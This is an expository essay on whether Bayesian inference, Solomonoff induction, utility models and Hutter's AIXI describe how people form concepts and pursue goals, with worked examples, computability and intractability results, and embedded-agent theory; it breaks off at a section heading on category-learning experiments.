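# Do Bayesian and Turing-machine models of agents describe how people form concepts and pursue goals?

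## The formal models, and what it takes for one to describe people

In artificial intelligence, economics and cognitive science, an agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. People and chess programs are both agents in this sense. A formal model of an agent specifies mathematically what the agent believes after a given series of observations and what it does next. Three kinds of model have shaped the theory. The Bayesian model describes a reasoner who assigns a degree of belief to each candidate explanation and revises those degrees using Bayes' rule. The program-based model describes a learner who looks for a computer program that would reproduce what it has observed. The utility model, most common in economics, describes a chooser who assigns a number to every outcome and takes the action whose outcomes have the highest average number.

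Much of this mathematics began as an account of how an ideal reasoner should think, or of how to build one. AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, combines all three models. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter claims a complete formalisation only for ideal rational behaviour and expects any model of human intelligence to be "messy". Psychologists have nonetheless used Bayesian mathematics to describe people since the 1950s. How well such descriptions fit the way people form concepts and pursue goals is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what each model implies.

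### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a hypothesis space, the set of possible explanations it can consider. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h), the degree of belief in it before the data arrive. It also has a likelihood P(d | h), the probability of the data d if h is true (the upright bar reads "given"). Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior probability, the degree of belief after the data:

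P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ [P(d | h′) × P(h′)]

The sum under the line runs over every hypothesis h′ in the space, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes someone who passes an apartment block surrounded by police cars and an ambulance on the way to work, and wonders about a break-in, a drug bust or a murder. Suppose that after seeing only the police cars, the passer-by would have the priors below, and that the ambulance is the new data. The numbers are invented.

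| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of an ambulance | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Drug bust | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.24 |
| Murder | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.43 |

Murder was the least likely explanation and becomes the most likely one, though the passer-by should still bet against it.

To predict something new, x, the Bayesian reasoner does not pick a winner. It lets every hypothesis make its own prediction and averages them, with the posteriors as weights:

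P(x | d) = Σ P(x | h, d) × P(h | d)

Suppose the street will still be closed tomorrow with probability 0.1 after a break-in, 0.2 after a drug bust and 0.8 after a murder. Someone who averages these, weighting each by the probability of that explanation, would expect a closed street with probability 0.42. Someone who considers only murder, the most probable explanation, would expect it with probability 0.8. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart by their predictions, even though they agree on the best explanation.

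Bayes' rule leaves the choice of hypotheses and priors to whoever applies it. It also doesn't cover how to handle a hypothesis that nobody had thought of when the data came in. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a problem for the framework because scientists regularly devise theories to fit old observations. The problem is at least as serious for psychology, because forming a new concept looks very much like acquiring a new hypothesis.

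### Programs, description length and Solomonoff's prior

Universal computation offers a drastic remedy: put every hypothesis that a computer program could express into the space from the start.

Turing-machine models of agents are based on a device that Alan Turing introduced in 1936 as an abstraction from what a person does when following a fixed procedure. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time and moves one square left or right, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, where to move and which state comes next, given the machine's current internal state and the symbol under the head. For example, a machine that adds one to a number written in strokes needs two rules. If the head is on a stroke, it moves right, and if it is on a blank, it writes a stroke and the machine stops. If the machine starts at the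 left end of 111, it leaves 1111.

A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine. It reads a coded copy of another machine's rule table from its tape and carries out those rules on the input that follows. Given the code for the stroke-adder and then 111, it leaves 1111 on the tape, just as the stroke-adder would. The coded table is a program, and an ordinary computer with as much memory as it needs is a universal machine.

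Programs give simplicity an exact meaning. A number made of a thousand 9s has as many digits as a random thousand-digit number, but Rathmanner and Hutter point out that "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely in about two dozen characters. A typical random number has no complete description much shorter than itself. Description length is the length of the shortest expression of a thing in a given language, and when the language is that of a universal machine U, the quantity has the name Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines it for a string of symbols x as

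K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

that is, the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x.

The claim that people favour short descriptions has little testable content until somebody specifies the language in which the descriptions are written. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however intricate, somebody could build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. A theorem shows that changing the universal machine alters K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This constant hardly matters for very long data, but for a person who has seen six examples of a category, it can outweigh all the information in those examples.

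In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned description length into a prior. Feed a universal machine with coin flips, one bit per flip, and ask how probable it is that the output begins with x. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so the answer is a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

(The sum counts only programs with no idle bits at the end, to avoid counting the same one many times.) A program one bit longer than another counts half as much; ten extra bits cut its weight to about a thousandth. The probability that the next symbol is b follows by division:

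P(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

Solomonoff induction uses this formula to make predictions. It averages the predictions of every program consistent with the data, giving shorter programs more weight, so it is Bayesian inference with the largest hypothesis space that computation allows. For example, suppose the data are the string 010101 and only two programs produce output that begins with it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints 010101 and then 1s forever. The first program is 6 bits shorter, so it gets 2^6 = 64 times the weight, and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 64/65, or about 98.5 percent.

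The method is highly regarded because its total error is limited when some program generates the sequence. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability the method gave to the true next symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter give a limit of K × ln 2 for the sum of these errors over the whole infinite sequence, where K is the complexity of the sequence. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the sum is no more than about 69. No machine can compute M exactly, so they treat the method as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate.

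Weighing all programs, as Solomonoff's sum does, also differs from searching for one. In a method due to Leonid Levin, which Hutter describes in the same guide, a computer gives each program p a share 2^(−length(p)) of the running time, checks whether any output solves the problem, and stops at the first program whose output does. Psychological theories of program induction, which model learning as a search for a program that would produce the examples seen, usually resemble Levin's search more than Solomonoff's sum.

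### Utility, reward and policy

None of this yet contains a goal. A utility function u supplies one by assigning a number to each outcome o. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

An agent of this kind picks the action with the highest expected utility or, equivalently, the lowest expected loss, so it may act on a hypothesis it considers unlikely. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, a patient has a 10 percent chance of cancer after a test. Missing a cancer has a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for treatment and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for doing nothing, so the doctor should treat the patient even though the patient probably doesn't have cancer. (Rathmanner and Hutter misprint 0.1 as 0.01, but treatment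 would still have the lower expected loss.)

Most goals take more than one step. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine defines a policy as a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. A reward function scores states or actions along the way, such as 1 for reaching the door and 0 for every other step. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines the value of a policy as the expected sum of such scores, with later scores shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is the one with the greatest value.

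Orseau and his colleagues, like many computer scientists, use "utility function" and "reward function" interchangeably. Distinguishing the two helps when the subject is people. A modeller writes a reward function to represent a goal, whereas an economist infers a utility function from choices. The economist relies on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that an agent whose preferences meet four consistency conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility.

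### AIXI

Decision theory already specified how an agent should act if it knew the probabilities governing its environment. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposed AIXI, a model of an agent that replaces those probabilities, when they are unknown, with a version of Solomonoff's prior extended to environments that respond to the agent's actions.

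It works in cycles. In the notation of *Quantum AIXI* (2025), the agent chooses an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes each candidate environment as a Turing machine that receives the agent's actions on an input tape and writes observations and rewards on an output tape. AIXI starts by mixing all the candidates. If ν stands for one environment, the mixture ξ is

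ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν

so that environments with short programs carry more weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) then defines AIXI as the optimal policy in this mixture. After a history h of actions and percepts, it takes the action with the largest Q:

a = arg max Q(h, a)

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [ r + γ × max Q(hae, a′) ]

Here hae is the history with the new action and percept added, and the inner maximum is over the next action a′. For each available action, AIXI takes every percept that might follow, adds its reward to the discounted best total obtainable afterwards, and weights the result by the percept's probability under the mixture. It evaluates each later choice the same way, up to the end of its lifetime, and takes the action with the highest sum of these weighted values.

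Suppose AIXI can press one of two levers, twice, and only two environments are possible. In the first, which has a 5-bit program, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which has a 7-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The weights are 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2. Ignoring the discount, pressing left first has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, because a failed press reveals which lever to use next. Pressing right first has an expected total of 1.2. AIXI therefore presses left first and switches if it gets no reward.

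*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no agent earns more expected reward across all computable environments weighted by Solomonoff's prior. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. For example, an agent built for a world where the right-hand lever gives the reward would beat AIXI there. AIXI is also uncomputable, because its prior is. Hutter reports that a workable approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a small version of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This result is encouraging for the design, but it isn't evidence for or against AIXI as a description of how people learn to play.

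### A computable brain need not be a searcher of programs

Arguments about minds and Turing machines often conflate three claims. The simulation claim is that a computer could in principle reproduce what a brain does. The program-search claim is that people learn by searching through program-like hypotheses for one that fits. The Solomonoff claim is that people's predictions come close to those of Solomonoff induction.

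Rathmanner and Hutter, two of the theory's advocates, accept a strong form of the simulation claim. They write that any physical system we know of is computable, provided the machine has access to random bits where quantum mechanics calls for them. But in the same treatise they call a fully consistent Bayesian belief system "obviously unrealistic as a model for human reasoning", because it would require perfect logical updating at every instant and because emotion and other psychological factors also affect how people reason.

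Their position is coherent, as two simple examples show. A computer can simulate a falling stone, but the stone searches for nothing. A one-line program can perfectly reproduce a device that always predicts 0. The device considers no hypotheses, and on the sequence 1111… it is always wrong, while Solomonoff's predictor soon becomes nearly certain that the next digit is 1. So if the brain is also computable, we cannot infer from that whether it searches programs or how well it predicts.

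Some of the confusion may arise because Turing started with what people can compute. As Rathmanner and Hutter state it, the Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever a human could reasonably be said to compute by a fixed procedure. The thesis therefore concerns people who already have a procedure to follow. It leaves open how a child without a procedure works out which things count as tools.

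The program-search claim and the Solomonoff claim are also independent. A learner might search a small language of programs and keep only the first one that fits. Its predictions could then differ widely from Solomonoff's weighted average over all programs. Another learner might predict almost as well as Solomonoff's method on the sequences it meets, but use statistical habits that involve no programs. An experiment that supports one claim may therefore provide no evidence about the other.

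### Marr's levels, and behaving as if

The vision scientist David Marr introduced the usual terms for these differences in 1982. His computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what counts as solving it. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the representations it works on, and the implementation level concerns the physical system that carries out the procedure. For example, two pupils and a pocket calculator adding 27 and 15 are all solving the same problem, and the answer is 42. They differ at the algorithmic level, because one pupil adds the units and carries, the other counts up from 27 on her fingers, and the calculator works in binary. The pupils and the calculator also differ at the implementation level, because the pupils use neurons and the calculator uses transistors.

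In this scheme, the simulation claim belongs to the implementation level, the program-search claim to the algorithmic level, and the Solomonoff claim, in its most plausible reading, to the computational level. Most Bayesian models of cognition are also computational-level models. Their advocates suppose that people get results similar to those of multiplying priors by likelihoods, but not that people do this multiplication in their heads.

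A person can behave as if they computed something without computing it. A child who has memorised the multiplication table can answer 7 × 8 without multiplying, and gives the same answer as a child who multiplies.

This distinction matters most for the utility model. Rathmanner and Hutter think it realistic to regard people as maximisers of some unknown reward function, because the function could be anything. But that generality may leave the claim with no content. Whatever a person does, a function that assigns 1 to exactly those acts and 0 to all others makes that person a perfect maximiser. To say something about people, a theorist has to limit which functions are allowed, for instance to simple ones or ones that stay the same across situations.

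Orseau and colleagues found a way to make the limit precise. They describe a system's behaviour twice. As a "device", it is a mapping from inputs to outputs; as an "agent", it is a goal together with a policy that usually picks the best action for that goal and sometimes slips. Each description assigns a probability to the behaviour, averaged over all the devices or all the goals in the chosen set. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

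P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability under the agent descriptions and D the average under the device descriptions. In the most general version of the scheme, longer descriptions have lower priors, just as in Solomonoff's prior. The authors take their informal examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor account of a falling stone, because it leaves the shape of the path unexplained. A thermostat sits on the boundary: "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short.

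They also tried the scheme on a triangle moving about a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and whatever is in front of it, which still allows more than 10^14 different rule tables. The agent descriptions have just four possible goals, one for each balloon. Some paths were better described by a device and others by an agent, so behaviour can at least be evidence for or against calling something an agent.

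The verdict is about description, however, and depends on the observer's sets and priors. Orseau and his colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays strongly even without the program's look-ahead search. The network is entirely reactive, a large list of numbers that turns a board position into a move, yet "it wants to win at Go" is still by far the shortest good description of it. A person could likewise be well described as maximising some utility without ever computing an expectation.

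### Tests of a model of people

Since a good description can come apart from the mechanism behind it, much depends on which facts about people a model gets right.

Group averages are the easiest data for a model to fit, but a model that fits them may not describe any individual. Suppose a model gives a new object a 0.7 probability of belonging to a category, and 70 percent of participants say that it belongs. Every participant could be 70 percent confident, or 70 percent could be certain that it belongs and the rest certain that it does not. Averaging can also make learning look gradual when it isn't. If every learner jumps from guessing to mastery, each at a different moment, the averaged curve rises smoothly, and a model of gradual learning will fit it. Fitting the model to each person separately guards against these errors.

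A stricter comparison scores each model trial by trial. The model assigns a probability to each possible response before the person responds, and the researcher adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the responses people made. This sum is the log-likelihood, and scores closer to zero are better. A model that gave the person's response a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22 on that trial, while one that gave it 0.5, as in a coin toss, scores −0.69. The log-likelihood only ranks the models being compared, so the best-scoring model may still describe people poorly.

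People's errors are often more useful than their successes for choosing between models, because very different models can give the same right answers. If a Bayesian model and a crude rule of thumb both sort the easy cases correctly, researchers can distinguish them by which mistakes they predict people will make, and on which items.

Response times are evidence mainly about the algorithmic level. Once a modeller fixes the order in which a search goes through programs, concepts that come later in that order should take longer to find. Response times can therefore count against a particular search procedure. They don't count against a computational-level model that uses Bayes' rule as a standard for what to believe, because the rule implies nothing about how long a judgement takes.

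The last test examines behaviour in a new task while keeping the model's settings from the old one. The child with the memorised table would fail it, having no answer to 17 × 8. Levine applies the same test to a thermostat. Suppose someone replaces the heater it controls with an air conditioner. A cold room now triggers cooling, and the temperature keeps falling. An agent that kept succeeding through many such changes would have to be sensitive to what causes what. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, if an agent does nearly as well as possible under every local change to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of that environment. He adds that the theorem does not settle how the agent represents such a model internally, or whether it represents one at all.

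## Mathematical results on what a mind could compute

Mathematics can rule out some descriptions of people without an experiment. If a model requires something no physical system could do, people don't do it, at least not exactly.

Proofs that a mind could in principle run any program are less informative than results about what no program can do, or do quickly, because many simple systems can run any program. For example, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, show how to carry out the basic operations of Lisp, an early programming language, in vector-symbolic architectures. These architectures, which researchers have used mostly to model human cognition, represent each symbol as a long list of numbers, and the Lisp operations become arithmetic on those lists. Lisp can express any program, so these architectures can too, within the limits of their memory and precision.

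### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's project of writing down a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates Putnam's argument for a predictor that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and gives a probability for the next digit. Two requirements seem reasonable. The predictor should be reliable, meaning that its probabilities eventually converge on the correct digits for any sequence a program can generate. It should also be computable, because otherwise nobody could use it.

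No predictor meets both requirements. For any predictor, we can build an endless binary sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 0.5, given the digits so far. Such a digit always exists because the probabilities of the two digits add up to 1. If the predictor is a program, this procedure can be one too, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never assigns the true next digit a probability above 0.5, so it never converges.

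The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession sets the probability that the next digit is 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of digits so far + 2). Both digits start at 1/2, and we can break ties by choosing 0. After 0, the probability of 1 is 1/3, so the recipe gives 1, the less likely digit. After 01 the digits are tied again, so it gives 0. After 010, the probability of 1 is 2/5, so it gives 1. The result is 010101…, a pattern that most people would recognise within a few digits but Laplace's rule never learns. A better predictor would learn this sequence, but the recipe would produce a different one that defeats it.

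If the brain is computable, the argument implies that for each person there is a computable sequence she would never learn to predict, however long she lived. But the argument constructs that sequence from her own predictions, and gives no reason to think she will ever encounter it.

Reliability is easy to achieve without computability. One way is to use a weighted average of all computable rules for assigning probabilities to sequences, with a positive weight for each. A predictor's loss on each digit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that digit. Sterkenburg proves that, on any sequence, this mixture's total loss is at most −log₂ w greater than that of a computable predictor with starting weight w. If a predictor has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss is therefore never more than 10 bits greater than that predictor's, even after a billion digits. By Putnam's argument, however,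 the mixture itself isn't computable.

### Solomonoff and Levin's way round it

No program can list all and only the programs that always deliver an answer, but a program can list all programs, including those that get stuck. Solomonoff and Levin built their prior M from this longer list, so some probability is lost. For example, if a program prints 01 and then runs forever without printing anything more, its weight counts towards M(01) but not towards M(010) or M(011), so these two add up to less than M(01).

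The prior M is semi-computable: a program can produce estimates of it that never fall and that converge on the true value. To estimate M(x), this estimator runs all short programs for a few steps, then more programs for more steps, and so on. Whenever it finds a new program whose output begins with x, it adds 2^(−length of that program) to the estimate. Nobody can tell how far the estimate still has to rise, because a program that has printed nothing yet might print x later.

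This is enough for the prior to escape Putnam's argument, because the class of semi-computable priors includes one that is universal for the whole class. The same reasoning does not carry over to predictions, which require the ratio M(xb) / M(x). This ratio can fall even though the estimates of M(xb) and M(x) never do. If the estimate of M(xb) stays at 0.02 while that of M(x) rises from 0.04 to 0.05, the predicted probability drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

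Sterkenburg uses a variant of Putnam's argument to prove that Solomonoff's predictions are not semi-computable. If they were, a program could write 1s until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed 0.5, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The estimate would always pass 0.5 eventually, because a reliable predictor assigns a high probability to another 1 after a long enough run of 1s. The predictor would therefore be wrong infinitely often on a computable sequence, which contradicts its reliability on all such sequences. The predictions are only limit-computable, which means that successive estimates converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

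Anyone predicting by a deadline must therefore decide when to stop estimating. If a program makes that decision, the procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make it, the procedure is again uncomputable. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. Every learner that could exist has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that let it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others. A similar no-free-lunch result limits what an observer can infer about preferences from behaviour. For psychology, this shifts the question from whether people are good learners in general to which biases they have.

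### How much depends on the reference machine

Which hypotheses a bias towards short programs favours depends on the programming language. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, illustrate this with a closed box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If a binary code first separates vegetables from fruit and then separates the two fruits, the carrot has a one-digit code and gets a prior of 1/2, while the apple and the orange have two-digit codes and get 1/4 each. If the code has a separate letter for each object, all three get 1/3. Neither code is wrong, but choosing between them amounts to choosing a belief about how common carrots are.

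The theorem that changing machines makes at most a constant difference gives limited reassurance, because it compares two machines, chosen beforehand, on longer and longer data. Sterkenburg points out that if the machines are chosen after the data, the probabilities that two machines assign to those data can differ by any factor. A more serious problem is that for any computable predictor, even one that always expects 0, somebody could choose a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg is concerned with machine learning, but the same problem applies to people, so a psychologist testing whether people approximate Solomonoff induction has to choose the machine before seeing the data.

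A universal machine that everyone accepted as natural would solve the problem, but nobody has found one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another. The attempt failed because the calculation required a stable set of weights, and none exists.

Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, for which the choice of machine matters more than it does for prediction. This is because a predictor receives the next digit regardless of its beliefs, whereas AIXI's beliefs determine its actions and therefore which evidence it sees. A bad prior can thus keep AIXI from having the experience that would correct that prior.

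Their "dogmatic prior" does this. For any computable routine, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect while AIXI follows the routine, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter show that some universal prior gives this environment a very high weight. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the punishing environment over the ordinary mixture, then departing from the routine is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore follows the routine if it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Both hypotheses predict the same experiences while AIXI follows the routine, so the evidence never changes the odds.

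In a task that pays a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted digit, one bad prior could make AIXI stick to a routine that gets only every third digit right, although tossing a coin would do better. Other bad priors make all actions look equally good to an AIXI with a finite lifetime. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a bad prior can also stop a version of AIXI with limited computing resources from acting at all. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, because its claims to optimality depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

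The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but the underlying problem also occurs in ordinary life. Someone who is convinced that every dog bites, and so avoids them all, collects no evidence against her belief. The theorem shows that ideal Bayesian reasoning and planning wouldn't necessarily correct her belief, so persistent false beliefs of this kind are poor evidence that a person isn't Bayesian.

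### Inference that would take too long

A computable method may still be too slow to use. Suppose objects differ in three yes-or-no features: large or small, red or blue, striped or plain. There are 2³ = 8 possible objects. A category includes or excludes each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible categories. With n features, the number of categories is 2^(2^n). Five features give 32 objects and 2³² categories, or about 4.3 billion, and a learner who checked one category per second would need about 136 years to check them all. After she has learned whether six of the 32 objects belong to the category she is learning, 2²⁶ categories, or about 67 million, still fit what she has seen.

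A large hypothesis space doesn't by itself make inference slow. If all 4.3 billion categories start out equally likely, every unseen object belongs to half of those that remain. The probability that it belongs to the category being learned is therefore always 0.5, which can be found without a search. This learner never generalises, because she has no bias. Proofs of intractability depend on how the variables in a problem affect one another. They usually concern Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables directly influence others, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

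A party has 30 possible guests, and each comes or stays away on the toss of a coin. The hosts have a list of conditions, such as "either Ann or Ben comes, or Carol stays away". The variable "everyone is happy" is true if all the conditions hold. Its probability is the number of guest lists that meet every condition, divided by 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), so computing it also shows whether any such list exists. A fast general method for answering that question, whatever the guests and conditions, would also solve many problems in scheduling, packing and logic for which nobody has found a fast method. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if it is at least this difficult. Nearly all of them believe that no fast method exists for such problems, but they have not proved it.

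According to CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same for approximate inference in 1993. The party example shows why approximation can be hard. To be correct to within a factor of two, an estimate of the probability that everyone is happy must be zero if no guest list is acceptable and above zero if one is. A looser estimate, correct to within 0.01, is easy to get by tossing coins to generate many guest lists and counting the acceptable ones. But using this method to estimate how likely Ann is to come, given that everyone is happy, requires discarding every unacceptable list. If only one list works, it will take about a billion tries to find it.

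These results undermine a common defence of Bayesian psychology, that people approximate the answer rather than compute it exactly. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) examines a calculation that many cognitive models use, finding the most probable way to assign true or false to a set of hypotheses given the evidence. Finding the best assignment is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low. Settling for any tolerable explanation therefore does not make the problem tractable in general. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout) distinguishes four senses of approximating the best explanation and argues that all four are intractable in general.

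Kwisthout and his colleagues accept that modellers' approximate algorithms run fast and give good answers, but attribute this to the problems on which modellers try them. The algorithms are fast only on some inputs, while the theory they are meant to support covers all inputs. Kwisthout and his colleagues don't deny that brains approximate Bayesian inference, and they expect Bayesian models to be useful. But they argue that saying "people approximate" doesn't explain how people get an answer in time.

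Intractability results and Putnam's argument both show that for every method of a certain kind, there is some problem on which it fails or takes too long. So nobody can match exact Bayesian inference on every problem in a reasonable time (assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution), and nobody can match Solomonoff induction at all. But among the problems people usually face, the hard cases may be rare or too large to matter, and an ordinary computer can go through all 256 categories over three features in an instant. The theorems therefore don't rule out that people approximate Bayesian inference well in everyday life, though anyone who claims that they do has to specify on which problems and how they do it.

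### Restricted problems, samples and costs

Some restrictions make exact inference fast. Suppose that the 30 guests stand in a row and each condition concerns only two neighbours. One can then count the acceptable lists by moving along the row with two running totals, one for lists so far in which the latest guest comes and one for lists in which that guest stays away. This takes thirty short steps instead of checking a billion combinations. More generally, tree-width measures roughly how tangled the connections in a network are. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference becomes tractable if the tree-width and the number of values per variable both stay small.

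This reply helps Bayesian psychology most because it turns a mathematical difficulty into an empirical hypothesis. If people reason well about some domain, their knowledge of it should have few tangled connections, and they should reason less well as the connections become more tangled. A restricted model may still describe people only as if they computed the answer, but van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues argue that "as if" explanations can satisfy a tractability requirement.

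Another reply is that people draw samples instead of computing probabilities. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* explains that, under standard assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from but hard to calculate. The party is one of them, since anyone can toss 30 coins and check the conditions, but no known method quickly computes how often everyone will be happy. The reply can be tested on individuals, because a person who sampled from her posterior would give different answers on different occasions. In the earlier example of the ambulance outside an apartment block, she would say "murder" about 43 times in 100. But Kwisthout reports that inference by sampling is also intractable in general.

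Resource rationality takes the cost of thinking as its starting point. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains when it applies the theory to software, Simon thought that agents "satisfice", meaning that they look for a solution that is good enough. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths gave the newer view its standard form in 2020. They suppose that the mind uses whichever available procedure has the highest value of

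expected utility of the resulting action − expected cost of the time and computation used

Suppose a person has to choose between two answers, one of which has a posterior probability of 0.7, and scores 1 point for a correct answer. Someone who calculated exactly would always choose the more probable answer and score 0.7 on average. Someone who drew a single sample and gave that answer would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Choosing the majority answer from three samples would score 0.61. If 0.02 points are deducted for each sample, the net score is 0.56 for one sample and 0.55 for three, so it is best to draw only one. Exact calculation would be worthwhile only if the deduction for it were less than 0.14. A person who gives the less probable answer 30 percent of the time may therefore be using her resources as well as possible.

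The result depends heavily on the assumed cost per sample. At a cost of 0.01, for example, five samples would be best. A modeller who sets the cost after seeing the behaviour, or who chooses which procedures count as available, could make almost any behaviour look optimal, just as they could with an unrestricted utility function. The theory makes testable predictions only if the modeller measures the cost separately, perhaps from response times, and then keeps it fixed in a new task. The theory also doesn't explain how the mind finds the best procedure, which may itself be an intractable problem. Evolution and practice could do some of this search in advance, but would probably find good procedures rather than the best ones.

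### Agents inside the world

Unlike a person, AIXI has no body, and its thinking is not a physical process, so nothing in its environment can alter the rule by which it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

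This limitation follows from AIXI's definition, which takes a maximum over actions at every later step. AIXI therefore plans as if it will always choose the best action. A woman considering a third glass of wine before a game of chess knows that it would make her play worse. AIXI could learn that drinking is followed by fewer rewards, but it couldn't attribute this to its own impaired judgement. None of its hypotheses could contain an exact copy of AIXI either, because AIXI is harder to compute than every environment in its mixture.

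The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and percepts. They prove that even in an extremely simple environment, where each percept copies the action before it, some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI from ever becoming reliably certain of this rule. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, so the failure might never occur when joint AIXI chooses its own. If joint AIXI rescales its probabilities so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns any environment without randomness, but whether this holds for random environments is unknown.

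More successful versions use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even if those programs use the same oracle. To avoid contradictions, it sometimes answers at random. An agent with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor use this method in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They construct a class of strategies in which every player assigns nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use, and an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

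In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace environments with "universes", hypotheses that cover both the agent and its surroundings. The agent's own actions then become evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, two identical agents might play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. An embedded agent expects its twin to choose as it does, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues cite earlier work proposing that this kind of reasoning describes human choices better than the standard theory does, but their own results are theorems about ideal agents and don't test that proposal.

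All these agents have unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter consider the main weakness of the reflective approach. An agent can therefore represent itself as part of the world and still compute indefinitely without using up time or energy. In people, being part of the world also limits computation, because thinking takes time and energy from the same body that has to act. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes modelling AI systems with both constraints, using explicit limits on observation, action, computation and memory. It is so far a research programme, without theorems comparable to those about AIXI.

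## Experiments on learning a category from examples

A learner who gives every possible category the same prior never generalises. People generalise, often from one or two examples, so they must favour some categories over others. Experiments on category learning test which categories people favour and whether they weigh them as Bayes' rule requires.

### The number game

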